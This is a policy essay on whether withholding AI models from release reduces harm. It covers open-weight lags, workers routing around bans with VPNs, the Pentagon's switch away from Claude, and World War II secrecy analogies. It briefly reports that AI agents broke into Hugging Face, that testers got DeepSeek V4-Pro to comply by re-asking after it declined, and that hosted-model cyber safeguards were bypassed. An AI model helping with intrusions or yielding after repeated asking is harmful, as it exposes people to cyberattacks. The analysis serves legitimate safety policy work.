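Safeguards on an open-weight model can be worth having even though skilled attackers remove them, because amateurs may not know how or may not try. But the safeguards also hinder some legitimate work, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

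Early access gives defenders a real head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a rate w and the head start lasts T years, the chance of success is

[w/(w + s)] × (1 − e^(−(w + s)T))

where s is the attackers' speed of substitution. With Commey's values of 2.5 for w and 0.95 for s, the formula gives about 8% for a head start of 13 days, which is how long Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon. It gives 33% for Anthropic's nine weeks with Claude Mythos Preview and 58% for the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues recommend. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time. Both companies also kept some safeguards in place after the wider release, which the formula ignores, and nobody has measured w or s for either model.

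Faster patching can help as much as a longer head start. Doubling the patching speed, w, raises the chance of success for a nine-week head start from 33% to 54%, while doubling the head start to 18 weeks raises it to 51%. If defenders are slow (w = 0.5) and attackers are fast (s = 4), the chance of success never exceeds 11%, however long the head start. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to results, such as tested patches and the number of protected systems, and not only to a date.

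The policy a developer chooses may not be the best one for society. Controlled access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, so a developer may restrict a model too much. Another may publish weights to undercut a competitor's product, leaving outsiders to suffer the harm from misuse.

### Employees and unapproved tools

Surveys such as Imprivata's show that unapproved use of AI at work is common, but not how much of it moved there because an approved system was withheld. To estimate D, a researcher needs a sudden ban and a comparison group that the ban didn't affect.

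At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later. People in other European countries could use ChatGPT throughout, so several researchers treated the ban as a natural experiment and compared software developers in Italy with those elsewhere.

The ban did reduce use, at least at first. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. The estimate covers only that week because Italians were finding ways around the block, which would hide more of the effect over a longer period.

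People usually got around Italy's ban with a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes a connection through another country so that a website can't tell where the user is. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) finds that searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day after the ban and returned to normal over the next three days. Over the working week, their share of web searches in Italy averaged 20.6 percentage points more than the paper estimates it would have been without the ban. Developers' output also recovered fairly quickly. The paper explains that people took a few days to find a way back to ChatGPT and then worked as before.

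The 20.6 points measure interest in a search term among all Italian internet users, not a displacement rate. They include people who looked for a VPN and never used one, and they miss people who already had a VPN and had no need to search. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) had no daily data on VPN use, but it also finds a jump in attempts to get around the ban. It still finds effects on developers' work and treats them as a lower bound on the effects of a complete block. D was therefore above zero and below one, and probably rose during the first week.

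The ban also differed from a typical workplace ban in ways that affect D. It covered everyone at once and left people with a simple way to reach the tool they already knew. An employer's block is even easier to get around, but an employer can discipline people who ignore it or, as the US Army did when it blocked NIPRGPT, offer an approved tool instead.

Italians who used a VPN reached the same ChatGPT as before, with the same safeguards from OpenAI, but their employers probably had less control over how they used it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* points out that many organizations prohibit VPNs on their devices and networks. This would have pushed much of the circumvention onto private devices and home connections, where a company can't check whether an employee has pasted in a client's file. R would be above one for a tool that the company had monitored well,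 and close to one for a tool it had never monitored.

Narrow access can push use elsewhere, just as an outright ban can. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. The Pentagon had kept the authority exposure of its own tools low, which made a private account twelve times as fast by this official's estimate. The official didn't say what kind of work this was, and nothing suggests that it involved restricted information. But employees gain more by switching when the gap between the approved tool and the best one available is larger, so D is likely to rise as outside models improve.

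### Customers who change supplier

A customer can also respond to a supplier's restraint by going to another supplier. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had until 27 February to drop the limits or risk losing a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic kept the limits, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. A federal judge ruled against the label in August, but the Pentagon had applied it under two laws, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government won in the appeals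 court in September.

Anthropic was limiting how its customer could use the model, not protecting itself against a breach. The case is therefore evidence about where use moves when a system is withheld, but not about whether exposure to a breach leads organizations to hold back.

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. A month later, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted the technology chief of Palantir, whose military software had run on Claude, as saying that the change had no operational impact. The contractor Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected minimal effects because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

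These accounts may make the change sound easier than it was. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court when Michael said the transition had "been great", and Palantir sells to the Pentagon. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people who relied on Claude would be slow. An analyst who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may miss the different errors that another makes, so R could be above one for a while even if the new model is just as good.

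The Pentagon moved far more of its AI use away from Anthropic than Anthropic had forbidden, because it moved the permitted uses as well. The two forbidden uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, may have accounted for little or none of its work, since the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use AI for either. A supplier that refuses a small part of what a customer wants can lose the customer, and then it can't enforce any of its limits.

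It is less clear whether the new suppliers impose weaker limits. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. But *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was demanding unrestricted access from AI companies while three other labs were negotiating their own terms. If those labs accepted the demand, contracts now place fewer limits on the military's use of AI. Surveillance law and the military's own rules on weapons apply whichever model it uses. The Pentagon's willingness to remove Claude over these two limits makes it more likely that the replacements have weaker ones, but that depends on the terms each company signed.

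The dispute has also made future restraint less effective. Michael told Vincent that relying on one company's model had been a mistake in any case, and the Pentagon now uses several. If one supplier refuses a use, the Pentagon can switch to another almost immediately. In Commey's model, Anthropic's refusal led its customer to raise s.

### Defenders who turn to open weights

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team wanted to use AI to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to leading models hosted by other companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers,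 and used it to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

All of the blocked work moved quickly. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared for this because its business is hosting open models and it has the hardware and staff to run them. A hospital during an attack might lack both the hardware and the staff. Commey notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized AI chips. Many of the defenders who would most need a substitute could download such a model but not run it.

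GLM-5.2 had weaker controls than the models it replaced. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, which matters for a tool that reads an attacker's files.

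But for this task the less governed model may have been safer. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed on Hugging Face's systems, whereas using a hosted model would have meant sending them elsewhere. R depends on the user and the task as well as the model. It was probably below one for an investigator working on a private system, but could be far above one for a criminal using the same weights.

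The incident soon became an argument against safeguards in general. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. He also claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical of the hosted models when he spoke to Forlini, though his company benefits when more people use open ones.

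One incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, and nobody has compared them with GLM-5.2 on the same evidence. Commey suggests that AI companies offer an emergency mode to investigators whose identity they have checked. It would cover one case at a time, in an isolated workspace, with records that the company could review afterwards. This would reduce D by removing investigators' reason to leave, and the company could still monitor their work. However, accounts with access to this mode would be valuable for attackers to steal.

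### How far behind open-weight models are

For people who can't steal a model or buy access to it, the wait depends largely on how soon someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* give the most useful estimates of this delay.

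| Source and period | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure, the most recent, compares Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, with closed models. The two organizations use different tests, so this figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July. Even within AISI's results, the lag depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises that test one skill at a time. It was almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network, which require long chains of steps, but AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks.

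Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new problems.

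The lags are all longer than the restrictions Anthropic and Google placed on their models, which lasted nine weeks and 13 days respectively. Attackers who relied on open weights therefore probably had nothing comparable during those delays. To get a comparable model, they would have needed a leak, a theft or another company's closed model. But a developer that withheld a model for years would soon be keeping it only from people who could not or would not use the open alternative. If a lag of six to seven months applied to Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in October or November.

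It could take longer. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The lag is also usually measured from a closed model's release, so it doesn't include any time the developer spent withholding the model.

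Open weights clearly give attackers a less governed substitute. The open models refused few requests when AISI tested them. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek completed fewer steps. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per browser version attacked. The developer of a hosted model could have noticed such work and closed the account.

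The law adds little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models covers some closed models but apparently no open ones. R for an attacker is still finite, because attackers can sometimes trick hosted models too. For example, the US government's June directive against Fable 5 followed reports that someone had bypassed the model's cyber safeguards.

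### Distillation and chip controls

Distillation can shorten the lag, because an open-weight developer that trains on a closed model's answers doesn't have to discover everything for itself. But it needs a large number of those answers, which it can collect if the closed model's developer sells access but not if the model stays entirely internal. A withheld model may therefore keep its lead for longer than the published lags suggest. The size of this effect is uncertain, because AISI's comparison measures how far behind the open models are without separating what their developers learned through distillation from what they worked out independently.

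Chip controls work in the other direction. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, where the developers of the leading open-weight models are based. Commey argues that these controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. They can also make large open models harder to run for anyone who depends on restricted chips. But criminals elsewhere can rent computing power, and some small open models need very little of it.

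Slower open releases would delay defenders as well as attackers, and possibly by more. In Commey's model, a group's speed of substitution is the sum of the speeds of all the routes available to it. Suppose open releases contribute 0.60 to each group. Attackers get another 0.35 from theft and bought access, for a total of 0.95, while defenders get only 0.10 from other routes, for a total of 0.70. If chip controls halved the contribution from open releases, the attackers' discounted delay would rise from 0.77 to 1.00 years and the defenders' from 0.95 to 1.33. The split between routes is invented, but the delay would grow more for defenders whenever they rely more on open models than attackers do. Chip controls would then protect people best if developers also gave many more defenders early access to the closed models.

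## Weapons withheld in the Second World War for fear of copying

In the Second World War, commanders withheld several weapons for fear that the enemy would use the same ones in return. Historians can compare these fears with what the enemy actually knew and did, while the speed at which attackers replace a withheld AI model is still a guess. A similar fear may explain Russia's caution with the Su-57 over Ukraine.

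### The debate over Window

Window was the British code name for strips of metal foil or metallized paper that bombers dropped in bundles to confuse radar. Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The strips also return echoes, most strongly when they are about half as long as the radar's waves, so a cloud of them can hide a bomber among false targets. Germany's Würzburg radar, which aimed guns and helped to direct fighters, used waves of about 50 centimetres, so strips of about 25 centimetres would confuse it, and anyone who picked up a strip could copy it.

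In April 1942, Britain's Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed to use Window, strips that confused radar. According to the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), they withdrew their permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that the strips would confuse the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns. If German bombers copied the idea, British night fighters would struggle to find them.

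The secret soon leaked. Airmen gossiped about Window, and the Daily Mirror printed a cartoon inspired by it. In October 1942 an intelligence report concluded that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who had guided the development of British radar, thought this settled the argument for using Window at once. But he missed the November meeting, where those present postponed its use again. Sir Sholto Douglas of Fighter Command still feared for his night fighters, and the deputy sent by Sir Arthur Harris of Bomber Command did not press for Window.

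By the end of March 1943 the Air Staff had estimated that Window would save at least 35% of the aircraft that the Germans were shooting down. It attributed 70% of these losses to night fighters, about half of which relied on radar, and the rest to guns, with radar involved in two thirds of the gun losses. Webster and Frankland criticize the Air Staff for assuming that a fighter or gun deprived of radar would never hit anything.

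Germany had few bombers left to retaliate with. The Air Ministry thought Germany could send at most 150 to 200 long-range bombers against Britain in a single effort, and in June it halved that estimate.

A conference on 2 April recommended starting to use Window on 1 May, but heard that the factories had made too little of it and in the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use until after the invasion of Sicily, where German aircraft might have used it against the Allies. At a final meeting on 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, still worried about raids on British cities. Churchill took responsibility for the decision himself, and Bomber Command could use Window from 23 July.

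Each department of a wartime government may count only its own share of the harm. Douglas and Morrison represented the people a German copy would endanger. Bomber crews suffered most from the delay, yet their command hardly argued for them in November 1942. Webster and Frankland find Harris's apparent indifference hard to explain, though he may have preferred to wait for the 1943 bombing season, having missed the main 1942 season.

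Germany was holding back the same device, which it called Düppel. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans feared that using it would give the RAF an effective tool against German radar. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) adds that Germany banned research into how the strips behaved, in case the research led Germany to use them and the Allies to respond in kind.

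### What Window did over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, their crews under orders to drop a bundle of Window every minute as they crossed the defended area. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly and the guns fired wildly. Only 12 bombers, or 1.5%, failed to return. At the average loss rate of the Battle of the Ruhr, which had just ended, the raid would have lost about 37.

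The advantage soon shrank. *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, from an RAF official history, gives 87 losses from the 3,095 aircraft sent on the four big Hamburg raids. That leaves 75 losses for the last three raids, about 3.3% of the aircraft sent, though 30 of the 75 went missing on a night of severe thunderstorms.

German pilots adapted to Window by hunting bombers over the target by eye, in the light of fires and flares. They adapted quickly partly because they had been trying out this method, which they called Wild Boar, before Window appeared. In the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a German radar operator recalls that radar played no part in his crew's success over Berlin in August. On the last night of that month, 47 of the 622 bombers sent to Berlin (7.6%) did not return.

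The electronic remedies took longer. By the end of 1943 Germany had fitted about 1,500 Würzburg radars with devices that helped skilled operators tell aircraft from Window strips. Its engineers had also developed a night-fighter radar that Window did not affect.

Webster and Frankland compare longer periods, which better show Window's lasting effect. Bomber Command lost 4.7% of the aircraft it sent on major raids during the Battle of the Ruhr, and 4.1% on the 33 major raids against Germany between 24 July and 18 November. This fall of about 13% was far less than the Air Staff had predicted. Some of it came from attacking places with fewer guns than the Ruhr. But many of the later raids went deeper into Germany, which gave fighters more time to attack, and German night defences were improving. Without Window the loss rate would probably have risen.

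### The cost of the delay

During the war, the British made two estimates of how many aircraft they lost because of the delay. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, calculated that if Bomber Command had used Window from the beginning of April to mid-July 1943, it might have saved 230 bombers and their crews. If the Germans had used it too, they might have saved 16. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, or a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength.

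A heavy bomber carried seven men, so these estimates imply that about 1,600 to 2,000 airmen would not have been shot down. Fewer would have died, because some crews escaped by parachute and some aircraft were smaller Wellingtons. But both estimates leave out the first year of the delay.

The wartime estimates also assume that Window would have kept preventing about a third of bomber losses. If it had reduced losses by only the 13% seen later in the year, it would have saved about 114 of the 858 bombers lost between 1 April and 14 July. The 13% could be too low, because it comes from comparing losses across two periods in which the defences were changing. Still, the Germans would have started adapting in April instead of July, so the estimates are probably too high.

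None of these figures include the bombed civilians. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War* estimates that Bomber Command killed 45,000 civilians in July 1943, five times as many as in June. The officials who debated Window were weighing risks to British airmen and British cities, not to the people of Hamburg, who would have faced more effective raids sooner if Window had been used earlier.

### The proximity fuze

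A proximity fuze is a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell. It picks up reflections from a nearby target and explodes the shell at the right distance, so gunners don't have to hit an aircraft directly or guess how long the shell will take to reach it. Baxter, the official historian of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, describes the project in *Scientists Against Time*. The American cruiser Helena used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese aircraft on 5 January 1943.

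The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed American and British strategy together, allowed the fuze to be used only over water, where the enemy could not recover a shell that failed to explode. If the Germans found one on land and copied it, their guns could devastate Allied bomber formations. Germany could also pass the design to Japan, whose aircraft the US Navy was shooting down with the fuze.

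Armies also wanted the fuze for use against ground troops, because a shell that bursts in the air can hit soldiers in a trench who would be safe from a burst on the ground. Tests suggested that the fuze would make long-range howitzer fire against such troops ten times as effective. Factories began making it for the British and American armies in November 1943, but soldiers did not get general permission to use it over land until 13 months later.

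The chiefs made an exception for the defence of England against V-1 flying bombs. During the last four weeks of the main V-1 campaign in 1944, the success rate of guns on the Channel coast rose from 24% to 79% of the targets they engaged. The fuze was only partly responsible, because the gunners also had a new radar and an electrical device that predicted where to aim.

The Germans had no such fuze. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American research office, writes in a foreword to Baxter's book that they thought it impossible and so prepared no countermeasure. Bush was not a neutral judge of his own project, but his account helps explain why German troops found the shells so demoralizing when they finally faced them.

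A recovered shell would have revealed how the fuze worked, but mass-producing it was much harder. Each fuze needed four or five radio tubes that could survive being fired from a gun, and was useless if any one failed. At the peak, 300 American companies with 2,000 plants produced nearly two million fuzes a month. Germany would have had to build a comparable industry under heavy bombing.

On 25 October 1944 the Combined Chiefs agreed to general use of the fuze over land. They planned to start in late December, but moved the date up to 16 December because of the German offensive in the Ardennes. American howitzers began firing shells with the fuze two days later. General George Patton wrote that it killed, by actual count, 702 men of one German battalion as they tried to cross the Sauer River. Baxter credits Admiral Ernest King with being willing to expose a closely guarded Navy secret to help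 the Army, a willingness to consider another service's needs that was missing from the Window debate for more than a year.

The harm from this delay is harder to estimate than the harm from delaying Window. Allied soldiers fought from Normandy to the German border without the fuze, but an earlier release would have given Germany more time to find one and copy it. Patton's figure shows how deadly the fuze could be in one favourable situation, so it can't be extended to six months of fighting.

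### The magnetron in H2S

Britain decided differently about H2S, a radar that showed bomber crews the outlines of coasts, rivers and towns through darkness and cloud. It used the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces powerful radio waves a few centimetres long. Such short waves give a sharper picture and allow a smaller antenna.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense explains that German scientists understood the advantages of short waves but had no sufficiently powerful source of them. In January 1939 Germany officially decided to concentrate on longer waves. A captured magnetron could give Germany the source it lacked. It would also reveal which wavelength to listen for, which mattered because Britain was using the same kind of tube in radar used to hunt submarines. Crews could not count on destroying the magnetron, because its core is a solid block of copper that is likely to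 survive a crash or a small explosive charge.

Bomber Command began using H2S radar in January 1943. The Germans shot down an aircraft carrying it near Rotterdam on 2 February, on only the second bombing mission to use it. They completed a report on the set within weeks and had a prototype copy ready for testing within six months.

The Germans gained more from detecting the H2S radar's transmissions than from copying the radar. By the end of 1943, their night fighters had a device called Naxos-Z that guided them to bombers using these transmissions. The Office of the Secretary of Defense regards the winter of 1943–44 as the most successful period of German night fighting, and attributes this to the use of British signals to find British bombers. By late 1944 Germany had largely caught up in radar technology, but it no longer had enough aircraft to carry advanced sets.

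Britain's benefit from H2S depended on the target. Hamburg was easy to identify on radar because of its river and nearby coast, and on the second big raid the crews who marked the target with H2S placed most of their markers close together. At Munich and Stuttgart in March, fewer than a third of the attackers seem to have come within three miles of the aiming point. Over Berlin in late August, only five of 468 bombing photographs showed a position that close. Harris kept hoping for better results than the equipment could deliver, and a more realistic estimate would have made the decision to risk using it less obvious.

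### German nerve agents

Germany withheld its nerve agents throughout the war. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, had discovered the first of them, tabun, in 1936 while looking for new insecticides. Nerve agents block an enzyme that muscles need to relax, and a small dose can stop a person's breathing. Germany later made thousands of tonnes of tabun.

The Allies had no nerve agents and did not understand what Germany had until they captured some in 1945. But Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, later testified that he had warned Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably knew about the nerve agent tabun too. Ambros pointed out that related compounds had appeared in public scientific papers and patents.

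Ambros gave this account after the war and had an interest in appearing to have urged restraint. Germany also had reasons to hold back besides the mistaken belief. The Allies had large stocks of older poison gases, had threatened to retaliate with them, and by 1943 could drop far more on German cities than Germany could drop on theirs.

This case differs from the others because Germany mainly feared retaliation. If the Allies already had nerve agents, hiding the chemistry would achieve nothing, but using them first would remove the Allies' reason to refrain. The delay deprived Germany of a weapon but benefited almost everyone else, because the weapon could have killed great numbers of soldiers and civilians.

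### When fear of copying justifies delay

A simple model can show when withholding a weapon benefits its owner. Let g be the owner's benefit from each month of using the weapon, and L the owner's loss from each month that the enemy uses the same weapon. If the owner starts using it today, the enemy follows after c months. If the owner waits, the secret stops mattering after n months, either because the enemy starts using the weapon anyway, the owner has a countermeasure, or the fighting ends.

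Each month of delay costs the owner g. It also saves L, as long as it postpones the enemy's use by a month. So if L is no greater than g, the owner should use the weapon at once. If L is greater, the best delay is

n − c months

or zero if c is as large as n. After that, early use no longer brings extra months of harm.

Suppose an enemy would need 12 months to develop a weapon without help but only two to copy it. If the enemy's use would hurt the owner more than the owner's use would help, the owner should wait 10 months. If the owner will have a good countermeasure in five months, it should wait only three. If copying takes a year, the owner has no reason to wait.

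Withholding a weapon therefore makes sense when the enemy has not thought of it, could copy it quickly, and would gain more from it than the owner would. The table applies these three conditions to the four weapons.

| Weapon | How long the owner held it back | What the other side had | What ended the delay | Does the rule favour delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window (Britain) | About 16 months | The same idea, also withheld | Rising bomber losses and a weak German bomber force | Possibly in early 1942, not by 1943 |
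| Proximity fuze | 13 months, for armies over land | No fuze and no countermeasure | Pressure from the Army, then a German offensive | Probably at first, not by late 1944 |
| H2S | Not held back once ready | No powerful source of short waves | Does not apply | No |
| Nerve agents | The whole war | None, though Germany believed otherwise | Germany's defeat | Yes, given what Germany believed |

The proximity fuze fits best, because Germany lacked the idea and, with Allied bombers overhead, had far more targets for an anti-aircraft fuze than the Allies did. The case is weaker on the speed of copying. Germany took about six months to produce a prototype of H2S from a captured set. It surrendered less than five months after the fuze was released for use over land, so at that pace it would not have had even a prototype of the fuze. The Combined Chiefs could not know when Germany would surrender,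 but by autumn 1944 they had good reason to think it was running out of time to copy the fuze.

Germany could have copied Window almost immediately, which favours delay. But by 1943 Britain had far more to gain. Portal estimated that Window would save 14 British bombers for every German one. This ratio is only a rough guide to g and L, because a German bomber that got through could kill many people on the ground. In April 1942 Bomber Command was smaller and less accurate, so the choice was closer.

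By the same reasoning, Germany was right to withhold Düppel, because Britain could have copied it just as easily and had more bombers to protect with it.

H2S radar fails the test because copying was slow and Germany had too few bombers to make much use of a copy. The model also leaves out the harm from Germany's Naxos-Z receiver, which detected H2S transmissions. Whenever a crew switched on H2S, it gave away the aircraft's position, whether or not Germany could ever build such a radar. An owner should subtract that harm from g, since it comes from using the device and not from the enemy having one.

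The model also assumes that each month of use is worth the same. But Window worked best on its first night, before anyone had adapted to it, so its first use was worth saving for an important occasion. At the start of 1943 Bomber Command had just over 500 aircraft ready with crews on an average day, and by late July it could send 791 to one city. The delay therefore made the first use of Window more valuable. This is a better reason for waiting than most that officials gave at the time, but it justifies a delay only until a planned date, and the Chiefs of Staff kept moving theirs.

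### Why both sides waited

At first, each side held back Window because it thought that using the strips might give the other the idea. They waited longer because neither knew that the other already had the idea and was holding back for the same reason.

The October 1942 report removed much of that ignorance on the British side, yet Britain waited another nine months. Even if the Germans already had the idea, Douglas and Morrison could still fear that British use would end German restraint, just as Germany feared that using nerve agents would end Allied restraint.

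The report could have supported the opposite conclusion, that Britain would gain if both sides used Window. If Germany understood Window and was not using it, German commanders probably expected to lose from such an exchange. The inference isn't certain, because Window helped bombers on both sides and both countries' cities could have suffered. Germany might also have lacked a supply of strips or not appreciated their value. But Germany's small bomber force also suggested that Britain would gain.

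Better information about nerve agents could have been dangerous. If Hitler had known that the Allies had none, he would have had one less reason for restraint. The Allies' own ignorance did not make them safer either, since they had not prepared their troops for nerve agents. Without knowing it, they were relying on Germany's mistaken belief that they had such weapons and on the threat of older gases.

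### How each side used the delay

A delay helps more if the owner uses it to prepare for the enemy's copy, as Britain did with Window. By late 1942 Britain was introducing radar for night fighters and ground controllers that could work despite the strips, so German bombers could do less harm by dropping strips of their own. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that Britain began planning to use Window only once it had this equipment. When German bombers started dropping Düppel, they achieved little against England or in the Mediterranean.

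American engineers also worked on defences against their own inventions. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) lists tests, in the last months of the war, of jamming against anti-aircraft shells that had proximity fuzes. A jammer that set off such shells too early could have protected Allied bombers if Germany had copied the fuze.

Another approach was to make capture less likely. The proximity fuze contained a switch to destroy shells that missed their target. This protected people on the ground as well as the secret, so fear of copying may not have been the main reason for it. The Combined Chiefs did not trust the switch enough to lift their ban, because the shells most likely to reach the enemy intact were those with a failed part, possibly including the switch.

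Germany's ban on research into Düppel, its name for radar-jamming strips, kept the secret from spreading through German laboratories, but it also kept German engineers from learning how to defeat the strips. They started modifying their radars only after the raids on Hamburg, when they could have started a year earlier.

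## Secrecy, export limits and hoarded software flaws since 1940

A few famous devices, such as Window and the proximity fuze, can't show how secrecy usually turns out. During World War II, the United States also ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, which is enough for a statistical study. American governments later limited exports of strong encryption and armed drones. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, kept some software flaws to itself so that it could use them. Some of this withholding kept a technology from others, some moved supply to another country, and in one case thieves published the secret.

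### Patents in wartime

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to suspend an application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. From 1941, an inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, as well as losing the patent. Inventors had no right of appeal.

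According to Gross (2022), *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, four government agencies reviewed the patent applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. This is unsurprising, because the inventor bore the loss if an order lasted too long, while a reviewer who agreed to lift one too early might have helped the enemy.

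During the war, the orders covered about one in 25 applications overall. In computers and communications, a category that includes radar, they covered more than a quarter at the peak. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all of them. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

Gross could not observe what German or Japanese engineers knew, so he measured disclosure by tracking vocabulary. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and traced their use in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. His examples from secret patents are "radar", "fission" and "penicillin". Words from secret and non-secret patents followed similar trends in use until 1945, when those from secret patents suddenly became more common and stayed so. In the books, words from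 patents that the agencies had reviewed but not made secret showed no such jump.

This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, though military classification and other wartime security probably helped. It is weaker evidence that they stayed out of enemy hands, as NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) puts it. A spy could have copied a radar design without any mention of it appearing in a book.

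Gross measured later invention by counting how often other patents cited the secret ones. The agencies had picked out important inventions, which attract more citations anyway, so comparing secret patents directly with non-secret ones would mislead. He therefore used differences in how long patents stayed secret. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in June 1945 only for months. If secrecy held back later invention, secret patents from 1940 should receive fewer citations, relative to non-secret patents of the same year and field, than secret patents from 1945 do.

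To measure commercialization, he searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. He also examined whether applicants kept patenting in the fields where they had received secrecy orders. The table gives the main results in percentage points.

| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any later patent cites the invention, all applicants | Secret patents filed in 1945 and in 1940 | 3 points more likely in 1945, not statistically significant |
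| The same, applicants without wartime research contracts | As above | 13 points more likely in 1945 |
| The same, wartime research contractors | As above | 2 points less likely in 1945, not statistically significant |
| Applicant patents in the affected field in 1946–50 | Each extra 10% of its wartime applications there made secret | 2.7 points less likely |
| The same, applicants without wartime research contracts | As above | 4.0 points less likely |
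| New chemical term appears in Du Pont's catalogues of 1944 and 1946 | Terms from secret patents and from patents never reviewed | Almost none, against about 10% |

Secrecy therefore seems to have reduced later invention, but only for applicants outside the government's research programme. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers and other trusted firms, which may be why there was no measurable drop in their case. They also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. AI developers share in a similar way when they give a withheld model to selected defenders.

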